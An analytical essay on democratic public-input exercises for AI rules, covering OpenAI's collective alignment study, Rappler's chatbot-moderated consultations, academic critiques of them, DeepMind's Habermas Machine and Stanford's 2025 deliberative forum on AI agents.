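In August 2025, OpenAI gave a much fuller account of a public-input exercise in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests that someone might make to a chatbot, and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and found that its rankings agreed with the participants' about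 80% of the time. They differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is hard to interpret. OpenAI chose the requests, and it acknowledged that it had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which may have influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Participants could write their explanations in their native language but had to read English, so Hiligaynon speakers who don't read English, for example, could not take part.

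To turn the rankings into rules, a researcher or a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not ask participants whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant. Rappler's chat room was better in this respect because participants voted on the drafts before they left.

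The same study produced a public dataset of about 15,000 criteria, written or rated by participants, for good answers to 986 requests (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

They also made a short version with at most four compatible, highly rated criteria for each request, and warned that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. One request asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full list, one criterion calls for relevant Islamic context and another rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, but the short version includes neither. A company that consults people in Senegal or Iloilo to learn about local context can easily lose that context when it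 shortens the list.

### Whether Rappler's consultations changed any rule

In March 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that it had made many changes to the Spec because of public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". Any employee can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text.

OpenAI does not attribute any rule to Rappler's consultations in these publications. It presents the Spec as a transparency tool, and transparency was one of the main concerns of Rappler's participants, but many others were also asking AI companies for it, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence. To establish a link, OpenAI would have to say which consultation led to which change.

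Don Kevin Hapal, Rappler's head of data, told DW Akademie that Rappler had many conversations with OpenAI during the project, "but in the end nothing concrete has come out". He was answering a question about whether Rappler had become an interesting partner for Big Tech, so he probably meant a business partnership, not what happened to the policy ideas.

Rappler's preliminary report of October 2023 appears to be its fullest account of the consultations. In its January 2024 article on the findings, Rappler mentioned consultations running into November but no final report. Without one, outsiders cannot tell what the later sessions added or whether the team finished refining the 95 ideas into constitutional policies.

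### Six assumptions, tested against Rappler's design

*How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, by Moats and Ganguly, is the most detailed critique of the grant programme. They analysed OpenAI's call and the ten teams' reports, and interviewed or emailed people from six of the teams, not including Rappler. Most of them had enjoyed the programme and said OpenAI did not try to steer their work. Many also had the impression that the company was not very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan.

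Moats and Ganguly argue that the call and most of the projects assumed participation had to scale up, concern a single model, take a single form, produce abstract principles, reach consensus and involve a representative public. Rappler's project fits some of these assumptions much better than others.

Moats and Ganguly reject the idea that a developer must choose between caring for a few people and serving many. Rappler partly treated this as a trade-off, using the chat room for reach and human moderators for depth. But its design did not rule out scale, because the team could always add more small sessions.

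Most of the programme was about general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT. Moats and Ganguly would like people to help design smaller systems for particular jobs, as Ubuntu-AI did with African artists. Rappler avoided the focus on chatbots by asking how AI in general should be governed, but that question was even further from particular uses. People who discuss AI in general have little reason to discuss how a bank in Iloilo, for example, should use it.

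Rappler clearly chose to offer more than one way to participate. Inclusive.AI, another grant team, found that people who trusted AI and people who did not differed in how satisfied they were with its process. Moats and Ganguly suggest, based on this finding, that people who distrust AI may need a human moderator, which Rappler was already offering. However, all of Rappler's forms of participation produced the same product, a list of policy ideas.

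The critique applies most strongly to Rappler's use of general rules. People cannot tell from a principle alone how to apply it, or what to do when it conflicts with another. One team told Moats and Ganguly that OpenAI preferred statements about what an AI should or should not do, and most teams asked participants for such solutions rather than asking about their problems. The Case Law team instead asked people to choose between answers to a specific request, such as how to remove a guest who refuses to leave an apartment. The team varied details like the state and the length of the stay.

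Moats and Ganguly tried another approach with a small group of teachers in Kolkata, found through personal contacts. The teachers had ChatGPT write quiz questions and then discussed what could go wrong. The researchers expected complaints about Western examples, but when they asked, a teacher said these were not a problem. One teacher worried instead that if ChatGPT produced similar questions for schools across the country, students would learn to predict the quiz.

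This was one informal session, so it is weak evidence about teachers in general. But the worry is specific enough to act on, and it came up after the group had used the tool for a real task. Rappler's participants also used a chatbot, but only to discuss rules.

Rappler's position on consensus was mixed. Two groups could vote for opposite ideas and have both recorded, but the team then pooled the ideas into one set of policies. Moats and Ganguly warn that values everyone shares may be too broad to use. American Republicans and Democrats might both accept their example, "the wisdom of elders is important", but it gives a chatbot almost no guidance.

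Rappler did not recruit a representative sample. Moats and Ganguly name Inclusive.AI as the only project that specifically targeted groups that might not get enough attention in such samples. This seems a little unfair to Rappler, which set out to include the Global South and grassroots concerns, but Rappler cannot show how well it succeeded without a breakdown of its participants. Moats and Ganguly also want participants to have a real stake in the outcome. They cite Marci Harris of PopVox, who told a civic technology conference that exercises like these are merely "market research" if participants have no such stake.

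### The argument over summaries and chatbot moderators

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali 2025, earlier titled *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*) classes Rappler's chat room, aiDialogue, as an example of facilitation, in which a language model runs the discussion. But Rai also summarised what people said, and Lazar and Manuali worry much more about summaries than about facilitation.

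They accept that a faithful summary would be good for democracy, because a government could take in far more of what the public tells it. An unfaithful one gives some voices more weight than others and gives the losing side a good reason to reject the result. They cite researchers who used language models to analyse public comments submitted to a US government agency and found subtle but significant changes of meaning. They also cite evidence that models pick up points many people make and miss rare but important ones. Suppose nine participants ask for more openness, and a tenth explains how an automated fraud check froze the money her sister sends from abroad. A model would be most likely to miss the tenth contribution, even though it is the most useful.

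Lazar and Manuali hold models to a higher standard than human summarisers. A person can be held accountable for a mistake, and different people's biases tend to cancel out, while a single model can repeat the same bias in every consultation that uses it. They also think the grant teams relied too readily on participants to approve summaries afterwards, as Rappler did with its vote. Current models almost certainly summarise better than the ones in the studies they cite, but that does not resolve the problem of accountability.

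They consider chatbot moderators fairly harmless but not very useful. They think people's unwillingness to spend hours on deliberation limits it more than a shortage of moderators does, and that people are more willing to compromise when they meet in person. Rappler's in-person sessions and its participants' preference for human moderators fit the claim about meeting in person. The claim about moderator shortages is less convincing for the Philippines, where an organiser who wants sessions in several languages on several islands could well run out of skilled moderators before running out of willing participants.

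Lazar and Manuali also point out that the participants in these projects, like jurors, calmly discussed questions that mostly did not affect them directly, conditions in which almost any method would look good.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), by Tessler, Evans and colleagues, is the best reply. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they base their case on the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements a divided group can accept. Each member of a small group first writes an opinion. One language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system then uses the predicted rankings as ballots in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winning statement. Members write criticisms, the system drafts revised statements, and the members vote again.

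In experiments, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups became less divided. The machine took seconds, while a human mediator took minutes. At first it weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, but after the round of criticism it gave minorities somewhat more weight than their share. So a language model does not have to leave out the tenth participant's opinion. An organiser can also choose and publish the rule for counting the rankings, which partly answers the complaint that nobody can inspect how a model reaches its result. However, the predicted rankings come from a model that is difficult to inspect.

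The evidence supports only part of what Rai did. Tessler and colleagues do not discuss gathering opinions or managing a live conversation, which were Rai's main tasks as a moderator. Their results are more relevant to drafting policy ideas. Rappler's accounts describe a vote on each draft but no round of written criticism and revision. Adding such a round would let a participant who agrees with half of an idea explain what is wrong with the other half.

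### Rappler's later consultations and the second Rai

Rappler kept using the chatbot moderator for other subjects. The chatbot's subjects ranged from AI governance to car-free cities, according to a Rappler article republished by MEXC as *Rappler among 12 global publishers awarded AI innovation grant* (2026). Hapal told DW Akademie that local governments had used it to consult their constituents and "then came up with local policies". Neither account names the local governments or describes the policies, so it is unclear how closely the policies followed what residents said.

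A local government is in one respect a better partner for this method than OpenAI was, because it can adopt a policy itself and residents can vote against a mayor who ignores them. People also know a lot about the streets they use every day. But the stakes are higher, so a transport group or a political faction would have more reason to fill the chat room with its supporters.

Hapal also said the work had become profitable because Rappler had sold AI-powered market research. Rappler needs the income, and a company that asks customers about a product is not obliged to make a decision in response. But Rappler should tell participants whether they are joining a public consultation or market research, since the same chatbot could be used for both.

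In October 2024 Rappler launched a news chatbot, also called Rai, in its mobile app. GIJN's *How Newsrooms Are Using AI Chatbots to Leverage Their Own Reporting* describes it as an outgrowth of the 2023 moderator, but Rappler presents it as a separate system. The chatbot answers people's questions rather than asking for their views. It draws on more than 400,000 published stories and on vetted datasets, including records of the past five national and local elections.

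Rappler's news chatbot, Rai, finds its material through a knowledge graph, a database that records how people, places and events are connected. A language model then writes an answer from the relevant passages. Rappler can swap one company's model for another's, so it depends less on OpenAI than it did in 2023. Rai is supposed to take in new articles every 15 minutes, but GIJN reports that its updates failed for several weeks one July, leaving some answers out of date. Gemma Mendoza told GIJN that Rai can also reply that it does not know the answer.

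The chatbot is part of Rappler's attempt to rely less on Facebook, where its traffic had fallen sharply. The app has its own discussion spaces, where AI flags possible rule violations and human moderators decide what to do. In February 2026 Rappler won a place in a nine-month programme supported by the Google News Initiative. Its planned project, which has little to do with consulting the public on rules for AI, was an assistant that would give readers background and personal recommendations, partly to attract more paying members.

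### The 2025 forum in the United States and India

Other companies have since tried a more formal kind of consultation. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the event, which involved Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants received briefing materials that outside academics and non-profit organisations had checked for balance. They also questioned experts and talked in small groups online.

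They favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to those uses if, for example, the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

The forum's 503 participants are close to the 500 people OpenAI required of each grant team, but all 503 deliberated, while most of any 500 Rappler reached must have only answered surveys. Stanford also describes its samples as nationally representative, which Rappler never claimed of its own. Stanford's account does not include the languages of the Indian discussions. If they were only in English, or in English and Hindi, the sample would have left out many Indians, much as an English-only chat room would leave out many people in Iloilo.

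The companies welcomed the findings in general terms, and Stanford announced a second forum for 2026 with more companies. In the statements Stanford published, no company committed to adopting a recommendation or to explaining why it rejected one.
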